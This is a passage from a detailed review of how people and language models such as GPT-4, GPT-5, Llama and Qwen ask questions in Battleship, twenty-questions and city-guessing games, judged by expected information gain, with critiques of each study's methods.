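The group with the first set adjusted, although it still used the templates for about a third of its questions on the poor boards. The group with the second set barely adjusted, and its difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance. People were better at filling the templates' slots than at adjusting. Their reused questions gave 0.40 bits more than a random choice among all possible versions of the templates would have, but 0.34 bits less than the best version.

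Reused questions were about half a bit less informative on the boards where the templates were poor than on the other boards (0.52 bits for the first set and 0.45 for the second). The difference is smaller in the averages for all questions because people also asked new ones. Seeing the templates did not improve people's questions overall, since the three groups' average scores did not differ reliably.

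In a footnote, Liquin and Gureckis report a calculation based on the six templates that people had used most in the 2018 experiment. For each of the ten boards, they picked the most informative question they could make from those templates. These questions averaged 1.43 bits, well above what their participants achieved. The participants were free to ask anything, but they would have done better by choosing the best question from these six familiar templates.

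The sample was poor, however. More than half of the 1,070 responses were not questions, were off topic or broke the rules, and further exclusions left 445 questions from 56 people. Inattentive people may rely more on whatever they have just read. The results did hold among the 30 people who wrote a valid question for every board.

A later study, *Seeking New Information With Old Questions* (Liquin, Rhodes and Gureckis, 2025), supports the main finding and suggests that people are more discerning. Adults and children aged five to ten asked about the hidden heads and legs of three cartoon monsters. Both age groups reused another person's questions, and did so more when the question was informative in the current situation. Whether the question had been informative before made no detectable difference. In some cases, children reused questions more than adults.

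The habit starts early. Dąbrowska and Lieven, cited by Liquin and colleagues, analyzed 333 questions from two children between the ages of two and three. About 90 percent of the questions were small edits of something the child had already said or heard.

### Children and twenty questions

Since Mosher and Hornsby's work, several studies of twenty questions have measured how fast children move from hypothesis-scanning to constraint-seeking questions. *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* (Ruggeri, Walker and colleagues, 2021) cites one in which about 95 percent of preschoolers' questions, 90 percent of first graders' and 83 percent of second graders' were hypothesis-scanning. In other studies, 80 percent of fifth graders' questions were constraint-seeking.

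Children seem to recognise good questions before they can produce them. *The Efficiency of Question-Asking Strategies in a Real-World Visual Search Task* (Testoni, Bernardi and Ruggeri, 2023) reports from earlier research that five-year-olds can pick out a good question but do not come up with one unprompted, seven-year-olds begin to come up with their own, and ten-year-olds ask efficient questions that suit the situation, much as adults do. The five-year-olds' difficulty resembles that of the adults who could rank Battleship questions but not compose the best ones.

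Some of the difficulty may be in putting a question into words. The Max Planck group MPRG iSearch made a wordless version of one of its tasks and found that even three- and four-year-olds adapted how they explored to the probabilities. *Preschoolers' information search strategies* (Chai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also notes that asking questions develops later than children's other ways of getting information, such as pointing or handling things. A low score for a young child's questions is therefore weak evidence that the child cannot tell which possibilities are likely.

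In a 2016 study of twenty questions by Ruggeri, Lombrozo, Griffiths and Xu, which Rothe and colleagues describe, adults' first questions were on average very close to optimal. People seem to do better here than in Battleship, but a near-optimal question is also much easier to find. A yes/no question that splits the candidates 30 to 70 gives 0.88 of the possible 1 bit, so asking about any fairly broad category will come close. On a Battleship board, where open questions are allowed, a sensible question may give 1.4 bits while the best one gives 4.

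### Adults searching photographs

People ask weaker questions later in a game, at least when they search realistic pictures. Testoni and colleagues analysed about 19,000 games of GuessWhat, a relative of twenty questions in which two strangers look at the same photograph online. One player knows which object is the target, and the other asks yes/no questions, paying a small fee for each, before making a single guess. The researchers kept only games that ended in a correct guess after fewer than ten questions, and these averaged 4.46 questions.

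To score so many games, the researchers had a computer model answer each question for every object in the photograph. Only objects with the same answer as the target remained candidates. To check the model, the researchers had 24 students do the same task for a sample of games. The target stayed among the candidates in 87.4 percent of the students' selections and 86.2 percent of the model's. The scores are therefore approximate, and scores based on human judgments would be too.

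Testoni and colleagues compared the players with two simulated askers: an optimal one, which splits the candidates as evenly as possible, and a random one, which divides them arbitrarily into "yes" and "no" groups. Over whole games, people's questions averaged 0.04 bits more than the random asker's and 0.25 bits less than the optimal asker's. On questions asked while more than one candidate remained, people averaged 0.08 bits less than the random asker.

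The random asker is a strong baseline. If every way of dividing eight candidates is equally likely, the average division earns 0.90 bits, because there are many more nearly even divisions than lopsided ones. A real player has to put the division into words, which is hard for an arbitrary group such as two of the chairs, the dog and the left-hand cup. The simulation avoids this problem, which Rothe and colleagues consider the hardest part of asking.

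About a quarter of the questions people asked while more than one candidate was left also had an EIG of zero. Once only one was left, players asked 1.13 more questions on average, usually to check the answer they had in mind, and 70 percent of these got a "yes". Checking is reasonable for someone who has only one guess and may have misunderstood an earlier answer, but it has an EIG of zero because EIG is calculated as if the player had kept track of everything perfectly.

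The zero-scoring questions at the start of a game are harder to explain. In photographs with many objects, 9 percent of opening questions scored zero, compared with 2 percent for the random asker. Some players asked "Is it an animal?" when every candidate was an animal. Testoni and colleagues suggest that such players wanted to establish common ground by making sure both players had the same set of objects in mind. As evidence, they point out that 67 percent of the zero-scoring opening questions got a "yes", compared with 50 percent of the informative ones.

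But a question with an EIG of zero is, according to the calculation, true of either every candidate or none. Common ground is a less natural explanation for the one-third of these questions that got a "no", which must have been true of none of the listed candidates. Some of them may have scored zero because of mistakes in the list of objects. When 27 students marked the possible targets in a sample of the photographs, their counts differed from the official list by about one and a half objects on average, even after the researchers excluded the two least accurate students. If a player was also considering a cup that the list left out, "Is it a cup?" was informative for that player, although it scored zero.

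## Language models and people compared in Battleship

Grand and colleagues have compared people with language models in Battleship twice, with different results. In the 2024 study, people asked far more informative questions than OpenAI's GPT-4. In the Collaborative Battleship study, presented at a machine learning conference in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 asked more informative questions than people, but two other models did worse than people. The studies used different rules and scales, so their scores can't be compared directly to measure progress.

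### One question about each of 18 boards

*Loose LIPS Sink Ships* compared the 605 questions that Rothe and colleagues had collected from people with questions that two language models wrote about the same 18 partly revealed boards. The models were the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the smallest version of CodeLlama, a model for writing computer code that Meta released in August 2023. Each model wrote 100 questions per board, whereas people had written between 26 and 39. As a baseline, the researchers generated 100,000 programs by applying the rewriting rules of the Battleship language at random.

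| Asker | Average EIG | Questions that became working programs | Questions with an EIG above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.27 bits | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-4, with examples | 0.77 bits | 88% | 59% |
| GPT-4, without examples | 0.66 bits | 40% | 35% |
| CodeLlama, with examples | 0.65 bits | 75% | 45% |
| Random programs | 0.36 bits | 100% | 38% |

The examples were 30 questions that people had asked about other boards, ten for each of three boards.

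The averages seem to leave out questions that could not be translated into working programs, while the last column counts them as failures. Only 35 percent of GPT-4's questions without examples had any value, so if its average of 0.66 bits covered every question, those with value would have had to average about 1.9 bits, but most of them were yes/no questions, which can't yield more than 1 bit. If untranslatable questions counted as zero, GPT-4's average would fall to 0.68 bits with examples and 0.26 without, and CodeLlama's would fall to 0.49.

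That would be unfair to the models, because people's perfect score for translation comes from data that Rothe's team had filtered before Grand and colleagues used it. The team had discarded 16 percent of the 720 questions people typed. If those questions are included, people produced a usable question 84 percent of the time, about as often as GPT-4 did with examples.

The larger difference is in redundant questions. Of the questions that had a score, 3 percent of people's had an EIG of zero, compared with 33 percent of GPT-4's (with examples) and 40 percent of CodeLlama's. GPT-4's informative questions averaged about 1.15 bits, not far below the 1.31 bits for people's. If GPT-4 had asked redundant questions as rarely as people did, its overall average would have been about 1.11 bits, and the gap would have been about two thirds smaller.

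A sensible question can still be redundant. "Is the red ship vertical?" has an expected information gain of zero on three of the 18 boards because the visible tiles already show the answer. On the eighteenth board, CodeLlama asked how long the red ship was, although this was already clear. Avoiding such questions requires grounding, which means fitting the question to the tiles on the current board.

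The examples may have led GPT-4 to ask more redundant questions. Without them, about one in eight of its scored questions was redundant. It mostly asked questions like "Is there a ship at 2-C?", which are informative whenever the tile is hidden. With the examples, it asked about the length and direction of ships, as people do. These questions can be more informative, but sometimes the answer is already visible on the board. The comparison is unreliable because 60 percent of the questions GPT-4 wrote without examples have no score.

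The models and people worked under different conditions, some favoring the models and some favoring people. The models with examples had read 30 questions from other players, while people had read none. The prompt also told the models to gain information about the hidden ships, while people earned their 20 cents for any question that followed the rules. But the prompt asked for a single question with no explanation, so the models couldn't first work out in writing what was still unknown, whereas people could think before they typed.

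### What the model knew about the board

To find out whether GPT-4 was using the board at all, Grand and colleagues described the board in three ways and also ran the test without it. The first description was a list of sentences about the visible tiles, such as "2-C is a water tile." The second was a grid of letters, with H for hidden and W for water. The third was a picture, given to a November 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Without the board, GPT-4, when given examples, simply continued a list of other people's questions.

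| Description of the board | GPT-4 with examples | GPT-4 without examples |
|---|---|---|
| List of visible tiles | 0.77 bits | 0.66 bits |
| Grid of letters | 0.62 bits | 0.56 bits |
| Picture | 0.54 bits | 0.34 bits |
| No board | 0.60 bits | 0.65 bits |

With examples, only showing the board as a list produced reliably better questions than showing no board. The grid made no clear difference, and the picture made the questions worse. Without examples, the replies to the picture averaged 1.11 words, so most of them can't have been ordinary questions and may just have been tile names.

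GPT-4 could therefore gain an expected 0.60 bits per question without seeing the board, more than three quarters of its gain with the best description of the board. If untranslatable questions count as zero, the gain is 0.41 bits without the board and 0.68 bits with the description, and the share falls to 60 percent. Either way, more than half of GPT-4's score came from knowledge of what people tend to ask in this game. For example, a question about the length of a ship is likely to be informative on most boards.

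### Choosing the best of several candidates

In their 2024 study, Grand and colleagues mainly wanted to explain how people come up with questions. They suggested that a person thinks of a few candidates, judges how informative each would be, and asks the best one. They imitated this with best-of-k selection, in which a computer takes k questions from a model, translates them into programs, calculates the EIG of each, and keeps the one with the highest EIG. The number k represents how much thinking the player does.

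| Candidates per question (k) | GPT-4, with examples | CodeLlama, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 bits | 0.65 bits |
| 5 | 1.16 bits | 1.24 bits |
| 10 | 1.43 bits | 1.55 bits |
| 20 | 1.65 bits | 1.83 bits |
| 50 | 2.04 bits | 2.31 bits |

With five candidates, both models came close to the human average of 1.27 bits, and with ten they passed it. Even the random programs reached 1.25 bits with ten candidates. At k = 5, the spread of the models' scores resembled that of people's, except that the top 10 to 20 percent of human questions scored higher than the models' best questions.

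Although CodeLlama's average question was worse than GPT-4's, it overtook GPT-4 as k grew. Variety helps because only the best question in a batch is kept, so one outstanding question and four useless ones beat five decent ones. GPT-4's questions tended to be decent but not outstanding. On at least 12 of the 18 boards, the best GPT-4 question printed in the paper asks for the length of a ship, which can't yield more than 1.58 bits.

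Selecting the best question also works only if the candidates include good ones. Without examples, GPT-4 asked only yes/no questions, and its best question out of 50 averaged just 0.92 bits.

The scores in the table are bound to rise with k, because a computer selects among GPT-4's k candidate questions by the same number that the table reports, calculated exactly over every possible board. GPT-4's score with ten tries therefore doesn't show that it asks better questions than people. The study's theory is that people also weigh up five or ten candidates in their heads, but the match at k = 5 is only indirect evidence for it.

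A fairer comparison is between a pool of human questions and a pool of questions from each model. The best human question on each board, out of 26 to 39, averaged 3.61 bits. The best of 50 averaged 2.04 bits for GPT-4 and 2.31 for CodeLlama, though these two figures are rough because 100 questions per board make only two batches of 50. People as a group therefore did much better than either model, even though the models had more attempts.

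Selecting the highest score also favours questions whose scores are inflated by their translation. On five boards, GPT-4's best question asks where some tile of a ship is, or where the ship is, and the computer scored it as a request for the top left tile. If the answerer may name any tile of a three-tile ship, that choice adds log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty unrelated to the board. The true score is probably about one bit lower than the printed one, which is as high as 4.73. One of the five, "Where is the purple ship located?", is of a kind that Rothe's rules did not allow. But people also asked for the location of "one red tile", and their questions were scored the same way, so the error does little to explain why they came out ahead.

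### Complete games

The second study used whole games of Collaborative Battleship instead of single questions. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Grand and colleagues recruited 42 adults in the United States and paired them at random. Each pair played six games, taking turns as Captain and Spotter, which made 126 games on 18 starting boards. Players received $8, plus 20 cents for each hit and minus 10 cents for each miss.

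Each model played the same 18 boards three times, for a total of 54 games, with GPT-5 as the answerer. On every turn, the model first chose between asking and firing, and a further prompt then requested the question or the tile. The prompts told it to think step by step, which the 2024 prompt had not allowed. Since each turn takes several requests in a row, the researchers tested only three models as Captain:

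- Llama 4 Scout, a small model that Meta released in April 2025
- GPT-4o, a larger model that OpenAI released in May 2024
- GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before it answers and which *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) dates to August 2025

GPT-5 did far more reasoning than the others, producing about 257,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per game, compared with 33,000 for GPT-4o and 40,000 for Llama 4 Scout. A game cost about $2.66 with GPT-5 as Captain and about $0.02 with Llama.

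The table gives the models' scores when they chose their questions without help. The researchers assumed that one answer in ten is wrong, which limits a question's expected information gain to 0.531 bits.

| Captain | Average EIG | Share of the maximum | Redundant questions | Questions per game | Equivalent chance of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 bits | 66% | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.19 |
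| Llama 4 Scout | 0.242 bits | 46% | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 bits | 56% | 14.6% | 14.1 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 bits | 89% | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.32 |

The last column gives the chance of a truthful "yes" that would produce each average if all of a Captain's questions had the same chance. People's average of 0.351 bits corresponds to a 19 percent chance, and GPT-5's average corresponds to 32 percent. Chances of 81 and 68 percent, respectively, would give the same averages.

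These chances are lower limits on the actual averages, because no real player asks 15 equally good questions. The curve relating chance to score flattens near the top, so a mixture of even and lopsided questions scores less than identical questions with the same average chance. For people, the less likely answer must therefore have had an average chance of at least 19 percent, and probably somewhat more.

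Individual questions vary widely in expected information gain. One person asked "Is orange vert?", meaning vertical, which had an expected gain of 0.52 bits, almost the maximum. Another asked "one in the bottom left corner?", which had an expected gain of only 0.12 bits because the less likely answer had a chance of about 5 percent.

### Redundant questions in complete games

GPT-5 asked about 430 questions in its 54 games, so its 0.2 percent rate of redundant questions amounts to one question. People asked about 1,030, of which about 30 were redundant. Roughly 150 of Llama 4 Scout's 800 questions were redundant, as were roughly 110 of GPT-4o's 760.

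These wasted questions account for most of the difference between GPT-4o and people. Without them, GPT-4o averaged 0.347 bits and people averaged 0.361. GPT-4o's other questions divided the remaining boards about as evenly as people's did, but roughly one in seven of its questions had only one possible answer. Llama averaged 0.297 bits by the same calculation, so its other questions were also less informative. GPT-5 outperformed people because its ordinary questions divided the boards more evenly, and redundancy had almost nothing to do with its lead.

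The count of redundant questions misses many repeated questions, because the noise formula gives them a positive score. It may also include some questions that were not redundant. Llama tends to use up its questions early, when few tiles are visible and few questions can already be answered from the board, so some of its zero scores may come from faulty programs or from the limited sample of boards.

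### Whether the players faced the same task

Everyone in the 2024 study asked about the same 18 boards, but players in the complete games shared only the starting boards. After the first few shots, each Captain was asking about a position their own play had produced, and some positions allow better questions than others.

In one experiment, a program chose GPT-4o's shots while GPT-4o still wrote its own questions. The average EIG of those questions rose from 0.296 to 0.348 bits, and the share that were redundant fell from 14.6 to 6.2 percent. GPT-4o's prompt for questions was the same, but it was now asking about different positions. It also needed far fewer shots, so there were probably fewer visible tiles to ask about by mistake.

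That puts GPT-4o within 0.003 bits of people, so the human lead over it looks doubtful. The lead over Llama is more certain, because the same change raised Llama's average only to 0.266. GPT-5's average rose only from 0.470 to 0.474. Its lead of 0.119 bits over people is more than twice the largest change that better shots produced in any model, so differences in board position are unlikely to account for all of it. Nobody has tested how much people's questions would improve if a program chose their shots.

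A cleaner test would give each model the positions from the human games and have it ask a question at each one. Grand and colleagues tested how models answer questions this way, using the 931 human questions in their SpotterQA benchmark, but they did not test how models ask them.

The difference in the number of questions affects the comparison less than it might seem, because good yes/no questions don't run out quickly. Llama and GPT-4o asked nearly twice as many as people, but there are about 2³⁰ possible boards, or 30 bits of uncertainty, and 15 questions at 0.531 bits each can remove at most 8 bits. When a program picked the most informative of several candidate questions from the same two models, they still asked more than 14 questions per game and averaged over 0.46 bits per question.

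The number of questions affects how much a Captain learns in a whole game. Multiplying the average EIG by the number of questions gives about 2.9 bits per game for people, 3.6 for Llama, 3.8 for GPT-5 and 4.2 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o has the highest total even though it wastes many questions. Captains could ask up to 15 questions without penalty, so people and GPT-5 could have gained more information by asking more than their roughly eight. These totals assume that the Captain makes full use of every answer, which weaker models may not do.

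The instructions probably favoured the models a little. The models' prompt asked for the most informative question, which is close to asking for the question with the highest EIG. Human Captains were also told to think about which questions would be most informative, and warned that careless questions could cost them their bonus, but the bonus depended on hits and misses. A player who suspects a ship at D4 may therefore sensibly ask about D4 before firing there, even if a question about half the board would have a higher EIG.

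Another difference is that people saw the board as a coloured picture, while models received it as a grid of numbers. Grand and colleagues chose numbers because GPT-4 had done badly with pictures in 2024. But GPT-4 had also done no better with a grid of letters than with no board, and only a list of the visible tiles had helped. Llama and GPT-4o might have asked fewer redundant questions if they had received such a list, though GPT-5 evidently had no trouble with the grid.

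Translation errors probably lowered people's scores more than the models' scores. This could explain part of GPT-5's lead, but nobody has measured how much.

The 42 players were ordinary adults who had just finished a tutorial. According to Valerio Pepe in *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing “Battleship”* (2026), an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, GPT-5 can beat the average player, but experts are still hard for any of the models to beat. He was talking about winning games, and the study doesn't score experts' questions separately.

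GPT-5 very likely asked more informative questions than the average human player, and Llama 4 Scout very likely asked less informative ones. GPT-4o's questions were close enough to people's in informativeness that which ranked higher could depend on who was choosing the shots.

### Models released since GPT-5

Nobody appears to have published Battleship scores for models released in 2026. GPT-5 already averages 89 percent of the maximum, so a newer model could improve on that by at most 0.061 bits per question, about half of GPT-5's lead over people.

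The closest evidence comes from another guessing game. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), six models try to identify one subject from a set of candidates, using only as many yes/no questions as they would need if each answer halved the set. The six include the 2026 models GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google. Two of the six start with questions that apply to only about a fifth of the candidates. If the answerer is truthful, such a question gives an expected 0.72 bits of information instead of 1, and the paper puts the loss at about a quarter of a bit per round.

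A one-in-five chance of a "yes" is close to the figure for people in Collaborative Battleship and well below GPT-5's 32 percent. The games are too different to rank the players across them, because dividing a list of encyclopedia subjects takes knowledge of the subjects, while dividing a board takes spatial reasoning. But a model newer than GPT-5 can still open with a lopsided question, even in a game where it needs to avoid one.

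## Twenty questions with a known list of candidates

Twenty questions is easier to score than Battleship when the candidates are listed. An annotator, usually another language model, answers each question for every candidate, and the sizes of the "yes" and "no" groups give the question's EIG. By this measure, language models from 2023 and 2024 asked good opening questions but wasted many of their later ones. Models that reason before they ask seem to waste fewer. None of the main studies had people play with the same lists, so they compare models with each other or with an ideal player.

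### Scoring a list of eight

One game in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* has eight candidates: elk, chicken, robin, starling, fox, partridge, hamster and buffalo. The target is the fox. All eight are equally likely at the start, so the entropy is 3 bits.

1. The asker's first question is whether the target is a bird. The annotator takes each candidate in turn, pretends that it is the target, and answers. Four candidates get a "yes" and four get a "no", so the question earns 1 bit.
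2. The answerer says "no". The computer removes the four birds, which leaves the elk, fox, hamster and buffalo, or 2 bits of entropy.
3. The model then asks whether the target is a mammal. The annotator says "yes" for all four, so the question earns nothing.

After training, the same model asked about a "large hoofed animal" at step 3. This question separates the elk and buffalo from the fox and hamster, and gives another full bit of information.

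The calculation assumes that the remaining candidates are equally likely and that the asker has ruled out all the others. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* acknowledges that both assumptions may be wrong for a language model, which may assign higher probabilities to some candidates than to others and may not keep track of every answer.

### Wrong and doubtful labels

A single wrong label does little harm when the list is long and a lot when it is short.

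| Question | Candidates left | Correct split and EIG | Split and EIG with one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a bird? | 8 | 4 and 4, 1 bit | 3 and 5, 0.95 bits |
| Is it a mammal? | 4 | 4 and 0, 0 bits | 3 and 1, 0.81 bits |
| Is it the fox? | 2 | 1 and 1, 1 bit | 2 and 0, 0 bits |

In the second row, the mistake makes a worthless question look good. Mistakes can also affect later turns. If the target is the fox and the annotator thinks a fox is a bird, the answer "no" to "Is it a bird?" removes the fox from the list. "Is it the fox?" then scores zero, even though it would win the game.

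Such mistakes were common in the early work. Bertolazzi and colleagues used ChatGPT as their annotator and found that it answered 83 percent of a sample of 180 questions correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would label all eight candidates correctly only 23 percent of the time. The mistakes probably cluster on awkward questions, which would make that percentage higher.

Some questions have no clear yes-or-no answer. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* gives the example of "Is it living?" when the target is a dinosaur. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, language models were asked much the same question about T-Rex and replied "no", "no" and "yes". The simplest solution is to insist on an answer. If ChatGPT replied with something like "I am sorry", Bertolazzi and colleagues added "Yes or No?" to the question and asked again.

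*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* instead allows a third label, "pass", for questions that are ambiguous or only partly true of a candidate. After each answer, the computer multiplies a candidate's probability by 0.98 if its label matches the answer, by 0.5 if its label is "pass" and the answer was something else, and by 0.02 otherwise. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

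Suppose the four mammals remain and the asker asks whether the target has a long tail. The annotator might say "yes" for the fox, "no" for the elk and hamster, and "pass" for the buffalo. If the answer is "yes", the fox's probability rises to 64 percent and the buffalo's to 33 percent, while the other two fall to about 1 percent each. If the answer is "sometimes", which counts as a "pass", the buffalo's probability rises to 94 percent, so a vague answer can be very informative.

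The question's EIG under these rules is 0.81 bits. An even split with no doubtful cases would have an EIG of 0.84 bits rather than 1, because the rules allow for mistakes. If the annotator had had to answer "yes" or "no" for the buffalo, the question's EIG would have been 1 bit with a "yes" and 0.81 bits with a "no".

### ChatGPT in 2023

To their knowledge, Bertolazzi and colleagues were the first to use this game to study a language model's questioning strategy. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of ChatGPT available between March and May 2023, as the asker, answerer and annotator.

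The lists are designed so that a question worth 1 bit should always be available. Each list of eight has two categories, such as fruit and weapons, with four members each. Within a category, two members share a feature that the other two lack, such as being sweet. For one set of 90 games, the features came from a collection of properties that people listed for everyday things. A second set used properties listed by ChatGPT, and a third had 16 candidates per game. The split by feature is not always clean, because people may leave out a property that is true but not worth mentioning.

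The table compares ChatGPT on the first set with two players whose results are calculated. The ideal player halves the list every turn, and the other names one candidate at a time, as a young child might.

| Player | Questions per game | Constraint-seeking questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal player | 3.5 | 57% |
| One-at-a-time player | 4.0 | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 7.2 | 74% |

(The figure for the one-at-a-time player should be 4.5 if it includes the final correct guess, as the ideal player's does.)

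ChatGPT asked a larger share of constraint-seeking questions than the ideal player but still needed twice as many questions. Its first question yielded almost 1 bit of information on average, but its later questions yielded less than those of the player that named candidates one at a time. This comparison is slightly unfair to ChatGPT because naming a candidate automatically becomes more informative as the list shrinks, though ChatGPT could also have named candidates.

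The uninformative questions often started with the second one, which had an EIG of zero in 39 percent of the eight-candidate games. Both full games that Bertolazzi and colleagues print show how this happens. In one, the list contains four fruits and four items of clothing. ChatGPT asks whether the target is a fruit, gets the answer "no", and then asks whether it is a piece of clothing.

Other things also go wrong in that game. The target is socks, and the other clothes on the list are a bra, a cloak and a coat. The answerer says the item is not worn on the lower body. ChatGPT then asks about a hoodie, a vest and a scarf, none of which is on the list. On the thirteenth question, the answerer accepts "scarf" as correct and announces that the item is socks.

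The answerer wrongly declared a win in 12 percent of the games in this set. Bertolazzi and colleagues kept only games that the answerer declared won, so ChatGPT's averages include some false wins and leave out its failures.

ChatGPT also kept asking questions after the answers had identified the target. It did this in 57 percent of games, and these questions made up 29 percent of all it asked. That is nearly four per affected game, when only one is needed for the final guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues compare this to preschool children, who also tend to keep asking, but the data on children come from other researchers' experiments.

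They suspected that ChatGPT was losing track of which candidates remained, so they had it write out the remaining list before each question. The average game shortened from 7.2 questions to 6.4, and EIG rose on every turn. The share of questions about candidates already ruled out fell from 13.5 to 8.4 percent. But about a quarter of questions still failed to narrow the list at all (25.2 percent before and 26.8 after), for example by asking about something true of all four remaining mammals. Losing track of candidates therefore explains only part of the problem.

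Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation, because ChatGPT did no better on lists built from properties it had supplied itself. With 16 candidates it needed 8.7 questions, only about one and a half more than with 8, while the ideal player needed 4.5.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also report games in which the answerer accidentally revealed the target and ChatGPT kept asking questions, which they take as a sign that it did not understand the purpose of the game. The example they print is weak evidence for this, because once ChatGPT is told that the item is a blouse, it immediately asks whether it is a blouse, as the rules require.

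### Llama 2 before and after training

*Learning to Ask Informative Questions* tested a smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, on five kinds of list. These are its results before any extra training:

| Candidates | Number on the list | Games won | Questions per won game | Average EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories of everyday things | 8 | 57% | 7.1 | 0.34 bits |
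| Mixed things | 8 | 51% | 7.5 | 0.29 bits |
| Celebrities | 8 | 71% | 7.6 | 0.35 bits |
| Two categories of everyday things | 16 | 44% | 9.5 | 0.31 bits |
| Mixed concrete and abstract concepts | 29 | 17% | 8.8 | 0.31 bits |

Even an ideal player would average less than 1 bit per question. Identifying one of eight candidates yields 3 bits in total, and the ideal player takes 3.5 questions on average because it sometimes has to use the last one to name a candidate it has already identified. It therefore gains 0.86 bits per question. Llama 2 averaged 0.34 bits on the first kind of list, about 40 percent of the ideal, and that average covers only the games it won.

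It had particular difficulty after negative answers. On the same lists, 74 percent of its questions had an EIG of zero after a "no", compared with 60 percent after a "yes". Its question about mammals in the fox game is a typical example.

The researchers then trained Llama 2 to prefer questions with an EIG of 1 bit over questions with an EIG below 0.8 bits. This raised its average on the first kind of list to 0.45 bits and reduced the average number of questions in the games it won to 5.2. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) later used EIG itself as the training reward in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, with candidates that the model proposes instead of a fixed list.

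### Forty cities, with and without reasoning

*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* uses a geography game to test the effect of written reasoning. The target is one of the world's 40 most populous cities, which the computer stores by region, subregion, country and state. Each model played 120 games, three per city, with a limit of 30 turns per game. In half of the tests the asker received the current list of possible cities, and in the other half only the earlier questions and answers.

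The study measures the information gained from each answer instead of EIG. If an answer reduces the list from 40 cities to 20, the gain is log₂ 40 − log₂ 20, or 1 bit. The two measures can differ greatly for a single question. Naming one city out of 40 has an EIG of only 0.17 bits, but a correct guess gains 5.32 bits. Luck affects the averages less because every city is the target equally often.

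Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B answers the questions and decides which cities to remove. Its instructions are to remove nothing if a question is ambiguous, so vague questions tend to score zero. The researchers chose very large cities to make sure a small model would have learned the facts about them, but they don't report its error rate.

| Asker | List | Games won | Turns per game | Gain per turn | Gain per game |
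|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | Visible | 100% | 7.1 | 0.78 bits | 5.32 bits |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | Visible | 100% | 8.0 | 0.70 bits | 5.32 bits |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Visible | 100% | 8.9 | 0.65 bits | 5.32 bits |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | Visible | 77% | 16.0 | 0.42 bits | 4.80 bits |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no reasoning | Visible | 100% | 9.3 | 0.64 bits | 5.32 bits |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | Hidden | 93% | 14.9 | 0.42 bits | 5.11 bits |
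| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | Hidden | 10% | 29.1 | 0.14 bits | 3.81 bits |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Hidden | 94% | 15.8 | 0.41 bits | 5.32 bits |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | Hidden | 8% | 29.6 | 0.17 bits | 4.95 bits |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no reasoning | Hidden | 81% | 18.7 | 0.35 bits | 5.21 bits |

Reasoning was associated with a higher gain per turn in all four comparisons. With the list hidden, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on language games gained slightly more than the ordinary version (0.40 bits per turn), but it gained about the same when the list was visible (0.63).

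The average gain per turn mostly reflects how many turns a game took, so it adds little evidence beyond the turn count. Narrowing 40 cities to one always gains 5.32 bits in total, regardless of the quality of the questions. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, 5.32 bits divided by 7.1 turns is 0.75, close to the reported 0.78. The difference is probably because the study averages the rates of individual games, which gives short, lucky games more weight.

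Qwen3-30B with the list visible gives the clearest comparison, because it won every game both with and without reasoning. It took about 0.8 fewer turns with reasoning, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, the reasoning and non-reasoning versions were released separately, so their training may also differ. A player who always split the cities as evenly as possible and then named the target would take 5.8 turns on average, so the reasoning version was within 1.5 turns of ideal play.

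The most dramatic results came with the list hidden, but they are weaker evidence about the quality of the questions. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B won only 8 percent of its games, yet it gained 4.95 of the 5.32 bits in an average game. The remaining 0.37 bits is less than the 1 bit of uncertainty between two equally likely cities. In most games it must have narrowed the list to one or two cities and then failed to name the right one before turn 30. This also happened with reasoning, though less often. Qwen3-8B then gained the full 5.32 bits on average but still lost 6 percent of its games.

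One possible cause is the prompt, which tells the asker to avoid questions that "reveal the specific target", although the only way to win is to say the city's name. But Llama 3.1 won 81 percent of its games without reasoning, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

The prompt also does not tell the asker which cities are possible. If Istanbul is the only Turkish city among the 40, the game counts as solved once the asker knows that the target is in Turkey. But the asker may not have ruled out Ankara. "Is it the capital?" is then a sensible question, but its information gain is zero. Hiding the list therefore makes questions harder to choose and the score less fair.

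The researchers also used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the questions that the Qwen models considered in their written reasoning but did not ask. They calculated how much information each question would have gained.

| Asker and list | Questions considered per turn | Turns on which it asked the best one | Gain from question asked | Gain from best question considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
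| Qwen3-30B, visible | 5.9 | 26% | 0.77 bits | 1.40 bits |
| Qwen3-8B, visible | 5.1 | 36% | 0.66 bits | 1.11 bits |
| Qwen3-30B, hidden | 7.6 | 25% | 0.43 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Qwen3-8B, hidden | 9.7 | 19% | 0.41 bits | 0.94 bits |

The "best" question here is the one that gains the most information for the actual target, which the asker does not know. If the target is Tokyo, "Is it Tokyo?" gains more than any sensible question about continents. The best questions can therefore average more than 1 bit, even though no yes/no question can have an EIG above 1 bit. A player who always chose the question with the highest EIG would also miss many of these "best" questions, so the table can't show how well the models choose. It does show that they consider several options, and that the larger model produces questions with higher potential gain when it is given the list.

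### Longer lists and newer models

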